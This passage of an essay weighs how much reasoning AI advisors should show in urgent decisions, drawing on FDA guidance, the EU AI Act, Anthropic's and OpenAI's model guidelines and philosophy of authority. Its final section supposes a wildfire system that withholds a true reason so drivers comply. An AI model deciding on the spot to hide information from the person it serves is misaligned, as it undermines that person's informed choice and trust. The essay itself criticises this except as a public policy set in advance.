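The FDA recommends that makers explain how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for example by showing which patient details matched which criteria in a clinical guideline. It also warns against information overload, advising makers to prioritise "the most decision-relevant information" and make further detail available as appropriate. This is similar to showing a short reason with the full argument behind a button.

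Two of its examples show how much the reasons matter when there is no hurry. A program that lists treatment options for kidney failure can escape regulation if it shows which guidelines it uses, how the patient fits them, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. It remains a device because the doctor cannot review why one treatment ranks above another.

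The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the review criterion, however good the reasons it gives, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review them. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, but the experiments under time pressure gave only mixed support for this.

The guidance includes pairs of similar programs that the agency would treat differently. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for the programs on the left if they meet the other criteria.

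| Device rules not enforced | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

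The two cardiovascular programs show the effect of time most clearly. Both could use the same inputs (weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test) and give the same explanation. A doctor planning years of prevention has time to study that explanation, but one worried about what could happen tonight may have to act before reading all of it.

By the same logic, an allergy notification's status could depend on the setting its maker intends it for. It could be exempt if intended for pharmacists reviewing the next day's prescriptions, who have time to look up an allergy, but would probably remain a device if intended for paramedics treating heart attacks.

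### Testing in place of reasons

The FDA keeps software that makes urgent recommendations under device regulation, where it can demand evidence that the software is safe and effective. It does not forbid these recommendations or require them to come with reasons. In practice, testing in advance takes the place of a review that the professional has no time to do, though the FDA does not describe it that way. The paramedic relies on other people having checked the software, as the pilot does with TCAS.

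Testing an AI system has an advantage over having it give reasons that nobody reads, but a paramedic can't tell from good test results whether a particular warning is based on the wrong patient's record. A one-line reason would let the paramedic check that.

The FDA's position takes little account of reasons this short, which users can check much faster than the guidelines and studies behind a treatment plan. Because the agency excludes all urgent software from the exemption, adding a short reason would not help a maker qualify. The maker might still add one to prevent errors or to strengthen its case when the agency reviews the device.

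### What counts as time-critical

According to Covington, a law firm that advises medical companies, the FDA's 2022 guidance already excluded software for time-critical decisions, on the grounds that it failed the criterion on supporting recommendations. Critics objected that the statute did not mention time. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved the exclusion to the review criterion, where it can at least argue that a review takes time. On 29 January it removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the earlier criterion. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to such software has not changed.

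Other changes were more substantial. Under the 2022 version, software was expected to list several options even when only one made medical sense. The new version allows a single recommendation. Covington also finds that it puts much more emphasis on usability and avoiding information overload.

On urgency, Covington mainly criticizes the FDA for still not saying when a decision becomes time-critical. The agency's examples treat a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but not a prediction of "future" events. They give no guidance on a prediction covering the next week.

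Some of the FDA's examples are also hard to reconcile. The agency treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but not software that suggests follow-up for a lung patient from their daily step count, even though the suggestions can include a chest scan. The difference may be how soon someone has to act, but the agency gives no figure in minutes, hours or days.

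A definition based on the patient's condition would also exclude a pharmacist rushing through a long list of alerts. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the material behind a recommendation. In a busy workplace, that assumption can be false even when no decision is urgent.

### The European Union's AI Act

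The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank emergency calls or patients by urgency, and much of the AI in medical devices. Using a system for urgent decisions can therefore bring it under these duties, rather than excuse its maker from them. Regulators can fine companies that breach the duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

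Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as an ambulance service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

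These requirements set no minimum length for a justification and no minimum time for reading it. The provider has to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a one-line reason could be enough if users are also trained. The standard could also be met when a paramedic understands automation bias but has no time to check the warning.

Article 86 deals directly with reasons, but for the person affected by a decision, who can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to uses listed in the Act, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whom a triage system had placed too low in the queue could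 therefore use it, but the man denied aspirin probably could not. Because the patient asks afterwards, the explanation takes no time from the crew during the emergency, but it comes too late to change the decision.

Under the Act as adopted, the oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation was also due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the oversight duties to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Which dates apply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

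### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Most people who ask an AI for advice use a general chatbot that no regulator has tested for their particular problem, and how much it explains depends largely on its developer. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith at Anthropic, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution covers the general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

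In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect users' right to make "decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then do as the user asks. A short objection is enough to inform the user, and arguing at length could pressure them.

Askell and Carlsmith also list faults that would make a response annoying and less useful. One is adding "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats that aren't necessary or useful". Claude therefore has reason to leave out much of what makes advice long, but deciding which caveats are necessary is difficult. For example, "matched by name only" looks like a routine disclaimer but could help the user notice a mistaken identity.

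The constitution defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. A paramedic might endorse following an AI's allergy warnings without reading the reasons if the AI had a good record and checking would take too long. But the paramedic would need to know that record, and people often overestimate an AI's accuracy.

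The constitution's general guidance on helpfulness contains no rule for urgent decisions. Its closest example is a user who will be fired if they can't fix some code. The constitution uses this example to illustrate concern for wellbeing, and suggests that Claude might notice the user's stress and consider whether to address it. It does not discuss whether the deadline should make the answer shorter.

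This gap exists because they mostly prefer good judgment to fixed rules. But they say clear rules make most sense when, among other things, errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. Emergency advice seems to meet that condition. A company that builds an ambulance advisor on Claude could set the rule itself by instructing Claude to give one line of reasons with every warning. The constitution asks Claude to respect reasonable product decisions like this without demanding a justification.

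### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is more specific about reasons. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer a question directly and, "when appropriate", to follow the answer with a rationale and the relevant alternatives. Two examples show what this means:

- Asked for the capital of France, the model should name Paris in one sentence. A paragraph about French history and culture breaks the guideline.
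- Asked how many piano tuners work in Chicago, the model should say "about 100" and then list its assumptions. Giving the number alone also breaks the guideline, and giving the assumptions first is a minor fault.

The difference is reasonable because a user can look up the capital of France but can't easily judge an estimate without knowing what went into it. By this standard, the aspirin warning needs at least its one line of justification.

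OpenAI wants models to be thorough and informative, but says redundant text "wastes the users' time (to wait for the response and to read)" and that excessive hedging and disclaimers also make the exchange less efficient. It favors longer answers for complicated topics and advice that calls for nuance, and shorter ones for simple factual questions. An emergency, however, can be complicated and leave no time for a long answer. When the model is speaking aloud and has many suggestions, OpenAI wants it to give a short overview and ask whether the user wants more, which amounts to giving reasons on request.

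The Model Spec's sections on clarity and length do not mention urgent decisions. They are guidelines, the document's lowest level of authority, and cues in the conversation can override them. If a user writes "he's choking, what do I do", the model therefore has grounds to omit the rationale. Developers can also set the length of answers in advance.

OpenAI supports users' autonomy in similar terms to Anthropic, and aims to give them as much control of the tool as is safe and feasible. It also links informing users to safety. It gives wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake a model might make, and says that giving users the information they need for "their own informed decisions" helps reduce the harm.

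OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision removed outdated guidance for models that could not reason before answering. The October version had allowed these models to show their working before the answer on hard problems, because avoiding errors mattered more than being direct. Newer models can reason out of sight, so users no longer have to read the working before the recommendation.

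The Model Spec has no legal force. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI's own tests found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model. Those figures cover the whole document, so they do not measure how often the models give reasons of a suitable length.

### Who judges whether there is time

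The four documents leave this judgement to different people, and some of them leave it to the model.

| Document | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The maker, by stating the intended use, and then the agency | Before the software goes on sale |
| EU AI Act | Nobody explicitly, but the provider and the organisation using the system must make oversight workable | During design and while the system is in use |
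| Anthropic's constitution | Claude, within the operator's instructions | In each conversation |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The developer or user, if they give instructions, and otherwise the model | In each conversation |

A judgement made before sale can draw on trials and expert advice, but it covers a whole type of decision, so it cannot account for how much a delay matters to a particular patient. A model that judges during the conversation could in principle account for this, but it seldom has the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". A paramedic would know how urgent the case is, but is unlikely to stop and type that out.

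A company can set a default for all users and still let each user change it. OpenAI says that in January 2026 it shortened the default time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer, after observing that users preferred faster responses. Users could still choose a longer or shorter setting. The setting affected waiting time rather than reading time, but an ambulance service could offer its crews a similar one for the length of the reasons they are given. Crews would choose it before a call, when they have time to think.

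Putting the answer first also lets users decide when to stop reading and act. The order of the supporting information therefore matters. If the long aspirin warning began with the benefits of aspirin and the distance to the hospital, a paramedic who stopped after five seconds would not learn that the advice depended on an allergy record.

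## Which recommendations call for stated reasons

Regulators and AI developers have set out who decides how much an AI system explains, but their rules mostly don't specify which recommendations need reasons. Philosophers have debated a similar question about governments, experts and doctors. Their arguments concern the user who acts on a recommendation, such as a paramedic, and the person it affects, such as the patient, though these can be the same person, as when someone is deciding whether to take a job.

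### Respect for a person's own judgement

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff made a very strict version of this argument in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, every rational person has a duty to act on their own moral assessment of each action, and anyone who obeys a command for any reason other than the action's merits breaks that duty. Wolff concluded that no state has legitimate authority, because states expect obedience whatever their citizens think of a law. The same premises would count against a recommendation given without reasons, since a paramedic who withholds aspirin without knowing why has not judged the merits of doing so.

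One objection to Wolff is that people can use their judgement to decide whose advice to follow. A paramedic who has studied the advisor's track record and decided to follow its allergy warnings has used judgement once, instead of on every call. A defender of Wolff could reply that the duty to use one's judgement applies to each act, but this seems too strict, because airline passengers would then have to ask why before bracing on a flight attendant's order.

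It is easier to accept the milder premise that people are entitled to make their own decisions and need the relevant facts to do so. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to treat people "as intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". That premise supports giving reasons to someone weighing a job offer. It is a weaker reason to explain the aspirin warning, because the paramedic is deciding about someone else's body and mainly needs to get the decision right.

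### A right to explanation

In 2009 the city of Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses cases like this to argue that people have a right to explanations from certain institutions. The argument has five steps:

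1. A constraint on decision-makers is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means telling decision-makers what matters to them, planning around the rules, and getting mistakes corrected. The interest is weightiest in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, such as courts and welfare agencies.
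3. Opaque algorithms and bureaucracies threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Explanations come at a tolerable cost.

One objection to the fourth step is that evidence of a mistake is enough to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would be unlikely to know that they could challenge the score unless someone explained why employers thought it relevant.

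The fifth step involves a dilemma, because an explanation cheap enough to give everyone may be too vague to use, while one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free experts to help them apply it. In Australia, a government algorithm treated earnings as evenly spread over the year, so many welfare claimants were wrongly told that they owed money. Once campaigners publicised this method, seasonal workers could correct the mistake without learning how the algorithm had handled their own files.

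Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Even if they are correct, a designer can still have good grounds for showing a reason, because a line that catches an occasional fatal error may be worth two seconds of reading.

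Vredenburgh's argument gives only limited support for giving reasons at the moment of decision. The right to an explanation belongs to people under an institution's power, so the man denied aspirin has a better claim to one than the paramedic, and he can receive it afterwards. The right does not cover low-stakes decisions, and Vredenburgh grants that an explanation may achieve little if there is no way to appeal.

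### Answering for a decision

People who exercise power over others may also have to account for how they use it. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from his research group, MINT Lab. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe proper consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. A paramedic has far less power than a government, but a patient who did not get the usual drug could still fairly ask why.

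The paramedic might reply that the advisor's warnings are nearly always right and there was no time to check this one. That is a good defence of the policy of following the warnings, but the patient still would not know why this one applied to him. He could learn the reason the next day, so accountability calls for a reliable record more than a longer message on the screen.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can still help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. But if the paramedic acted on a bare warning and later copied the advisor's full argument into the patient's notes, the notes would contain reasons the paramedic hadn't considered when acting. An honest record would show what was on the screen at the time and keep any later explanation separate.

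### Raz on following an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that it can be rational to follow a directive instead of weighing the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three linked claims, which apply to the aspirin warning as follows:

1. A directive should reflect reasons that already apply to the person who receives it. The paramedic already has reason to avoid causing an allergic reaction.
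2. The usual way to justify an authority is to show that people would comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by weighing the reasons themselves.
3. The directive then replaces people's own weighing of those reasons, instead of being one more thing to weigh.

An invented example shows why the third claim matters. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions the advisor is right 95 times and the paramedic, judging alone, is right 85 times. They disagree in 14 cases, and the advisor is right in 12 of them and the paramedic in two. A paramedic who overrules the advisor in half of these cases, chosen at random, will be right about 90 times in 100. To do better than 95, the paramedic must pick out the two disagreements in which the advisor is wrong.

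Raz said much the same of experts, writing that benefiting from one "requires taking the expert advice and allowing it to pre-empt my own assessment" (quoted in McMyler, 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*). McMyler doubts that one reason for believing something can exclude others in this way. This matters less for action, because the paramedic can withhold the aspirin while still suspecting that the man is not allergic.

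A more practical objection is that the authority may not know everything the user knows. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks AI makes this problem worse, because people may assume that such a successful system has already taken their own evidence into account. Lange would have people defer to a proven AI by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
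- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A bare recommendation makes the last of these hard to recognise, because it does not show what the system relied on.

Raz answered a related objection, that it is irrational to follow a rule while ignoring the facts of the case. He replied that people can watch for clear cases in which they should override the rule, and otherwise follow it. A short reason that the paramedic can check helps with this, so it fits Raz's view well. A long argument is harder to justify on that view because it prompts the paramedic to weigh everything again.

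Raz was mainly explaining how authorities can impose duties, which an adviser does not do. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions but has no duty to obey them. Similarly, Raz's argument can show that it is sensible for the paramedic to defer to an AI, but not that the paramedic has a duty to. People also need to know what a tool can do before they defer to it, which they can learn in training. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people let a calculator replace their own working, whereas they must check an AI's summary of documents against the originals.

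### London on accuracy and explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have also trusted plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. If careful testing is the best guide to what helps patients, choosing a less accurate AI because people can understand it will harm some patients. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, in which AI has to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

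One objection is that an accurate system can still mislead people about what its output means. A well-known model of pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The model was right, but only because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. London replies that each system should be restricted to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

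That reply does not help when the system is working within its task but has the wrong patient's record. London was arguing against a general requirement that people be able to understand how a model works, especially if meeting it makes the model less accurate. Displaying the allergy entry beside a warning does not make the advisor less accurate, so his argument is no reason to leave it out. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

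### The emergency exception

Doctors must normally tell patients about a treatment's risks and get their consent, but the law makes an exception for emergencies. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court said the exception applies when a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and the harm from not treating them is imminent and greater than the treatment's potential harm. A common justification is that most people would want to live, so the doctor can presume consent unless there is evidence of a refusal.

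The exception for patients who cannot decide supports, at most, cutting the reasons down to what a hurried user has time for. It is only a loose analogy for presuming that the user wants the recommendation now and the reasons later, because the paramedic is awake and can read a line of text. Even under the exception, the doctor must still have good reasons and explain them once the patient recovers.

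### Seven features that matter

These arguments apply more to some recommendations than to others. Of the seven features considered here, whether the user can check the reason has the best experimental support. Reasons helped with the hardest mazes and the law-school questions, where people could check them, but hardly changed accuracy when people could confirm the stated facts but those facts did not settle the answer. The other features are much weaker grounds for showing a hurried user a reason they can't check.

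A reason is also more useful when the user knows something the system does not. Lange's argument and Chan's experiment with lenders who had private information both support this.

When stakes are high, each error that a reason prevents would have done more harm. High stakes do not always justify a longer explanation, though, because in an emergency each second of delay usually does more harm too. Evidence on whether higher stakes make people more careful is mixed. Higher pay made people more careful with mazes, but a penalty for errors hardly improved accuracy on hotel reviews.

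If the user can easily reverse a decision, they can act first and read the reasons later. One option may be easier to reverse than another. If a paramedic withholds aspirin, the hospital can still give it, though the delay may do harm, whereas a dose the patient has absorbed can't easily be undone. Programmers told Salerno and colleagues that they look more closely at requests to change or delete files, but no experiment described here has tested whether reasons help more with irreversible actions.

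Some choices depend on the user's values. Raz accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than making the best decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a gift for a parent. If a recommendation assumes the user cares most about money, the user needs to know that. But naming a value is not enough, because the same value can support opposite choices, as concern for one's children did in the promotion dilemma that Park and colleagues used. A persuasive case for one side is also risky, as the MIT Solve screeners showed. No experiment described here has tested whether stating the assumed values leads to better choices.

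When advice surprises a user, either the user or the system has probably missed something, and a reason can help the user find out which. The interviews with social media users and Spillner and colleagues' experiment suggest that people want reasons for such advice and spend longer on it, but they do not suggest that people then make better decisions.

Finally, users may have to defend a decision later. Ambulance clinicians told Hou and colleagues that they worried about liability for an AI's mistakes. No one has tested whether stated reasons would help them give an honest account. Still, the ethical argument for keeping a record is strong, and doing so takes no time from the emergency.

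### Five recommendations

The table applies these features to five invented cases.

| Recommendation | State at once | Keep on request | Explain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic's drug warning | "Do not give aspirin. The record lists an allergy to it", and any doubt about whose record it is | The type and date of the reaction, other risks, alternative drugs | The full argument, and whether the record was correct |
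| Evacuation route | "Turn left. Fire has closed the bridge ahead" | The map, other routes, the time of the last report | How officials chose the route |
| Agent's request to delete files | What it would delete, why, and whether the user can restore it | The full list of files and the command | A log of what the agent deleted |
| Same-day job offer | The recommendation, the values it assumes, and the main points on each side | Detailed figures and their sources | A summary of the reasons, if the user wants one |
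| Routine spelling correction | The corrected word | The dictionary entry | Nothing |

The drug warning has nearly every feature that favours a short reason. A mistake could kill the patient, the check is quick, and he may know more than his record contains. The details about asthma and polyps can go behind a button, because weighing them against the benefits of aspirin would take too long. If the advisor matched the record by name alone, the screen should show that from the start, since it could change the decision.

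A driver escaping a wildfire usually can't check whether a bridge two miles away has closed. It's still worth briefly mentioning the closure, because that may persuade a driver who would otherwise take the familiar road, and it lets someone who has just crossed the bridge realise that the report is wrong. But officials may have a different reason for the route, such as sending some drivers a slower way to prevent traffic jams. Raz thought that securing this kind of coordination was a major source of political authority. A driver who takes a slower and perhaps riskier road for other people's benefit could reasonably expect to know about the policy. Officials can explain it before the fire season so that the message during the fire can be short.

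Deleting files is seldom urgent, so the agent can wait while the user reads. The greater danger is that a user tired of prompts will approve this one without reading it. A prompt might read "Delete 214 photos from Old Backup? Each has a copy in Photos. You cannot undo this." The user can open Photos to check that the copies are there. Moving the photos to a recycle bin would be better, because the user could then restore them and the agent might not need to interrupt.

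Someone who must answer a job offer by five o'clock still has hours to think and can easily spare twenty seconds to read the AI's reasons. They can use a full argument, provided it covers both sides. The choice is also theirs, so the AI could make its advice conditional: "Decline if living near your parents matters more to you than the extra pay." It could also suggest asking the employer for another day, which might remove the time pressure.

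Changing "recieve" to "receive" needs no explanation, because the writer can see that it is right and can easily undo it. But a program that silently changed "hydroxyzine" (an antihistamine) to "hydralazine" (a blood-pressure drug) in a prescription could do serious harm, and a busy doctor might not notice. The program should leave the word alone and ask which drug the doctor meant.

### When a true reason could be fatal

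Suppose a driver is leaving a wildfire on the last open road, and the system advises "Keep driving" because the fire will cross the road in three minutes. The system predicts that some drivers who learn this will freeze or turn back, and die as a result. The designers have to decide whether the system should leave the reason out.

A hypothetical example shows the case for withholding the reason. Suppose the advice is right for 95 of every 100 drivers, and any driver who does the wrong thing dies. Without the reason, all 95 follow the advice and live, and one of the other five notices that it is wrong, so four people die. With the reason, three of the five notice the error, but 8% of the 95 hesitate and die, so about ten people die in total. Withholding the reason saves five or six lives, and by Raz's test the drivers do better by following the order. Most would probably have agreed to this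 if asked before the fire, much as the law presumes that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment. The system also has told them nothing false.

However, the result depends on how many drivers hesitate. If 1% hesitated instead of 8%, about three people would die with the reason and four without it. The number of deaths would be the same either way at about 2%. No experiment described here has measured how often reasons cause such hesitation in a life-threatening emergency. The system that predicts the hesitation may also have chosen the road. If its map of the fire is wrong, hiding the reason removes one of the driver's few chances to notice the error.

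A driver who hesitates may also have a good reason. She may be stopping to call her son, who is in a car ten minutes behind, to warn him before the road closes. The system would count the stop as an error because it has no information about her son.

Medical consent law offers a partial parallel. The court in *Canterbury v. Spence* let doctors withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not information that might merely lead the patient to refuse a treatment the doctor thinks necessary. Withholding a reason because the driver might not comply seems uncomfortably close to withholding information because the patient might refuse. Someone defending it could answer that a patient usually has time to think before refusing, whereas a driver who freezes in front of a fire has not really decided anything.

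Leaving out a reason because the user might act on it, rather than because there is no time to read it, can also harm other users. If people learn that a system does this, they can no longer tell whether it left out a reason to save time or to hide something. They may then hesitate over orders they would previously have followed immediately.

Withholding reasons seems defensible only as a policy that people set in advance and make public. An emergency service could test how drivers react to different messages, tell residents that some orders will come without reasons, and explain those orders after the fire. Pilots already accept something similar when they train to obey collision-avoidance orders. It is much harder to defend a system that decides on the spot that a particular person should not know the truth. Whatever the policy, the system should not lie, for example by answering "yes"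 if the driver asks whether the road is safe. Askell and Carlsmith rank honesty, as part of being ethical, above helpfulness in Claude's priorities, but that ranking alone does not settle when silence becomes deceptive.

Designers may be able to avoid the choice by stating a better reason. "Keep driving. Stopping here is more dangerous" is true, takes about two seconds to read, and gives the driver the most important comparison. It still leaves out the three minutes, which the woman with a son behind her would want to know about. Designers would also have to test it, because "dangerous" might make some drivers brake.
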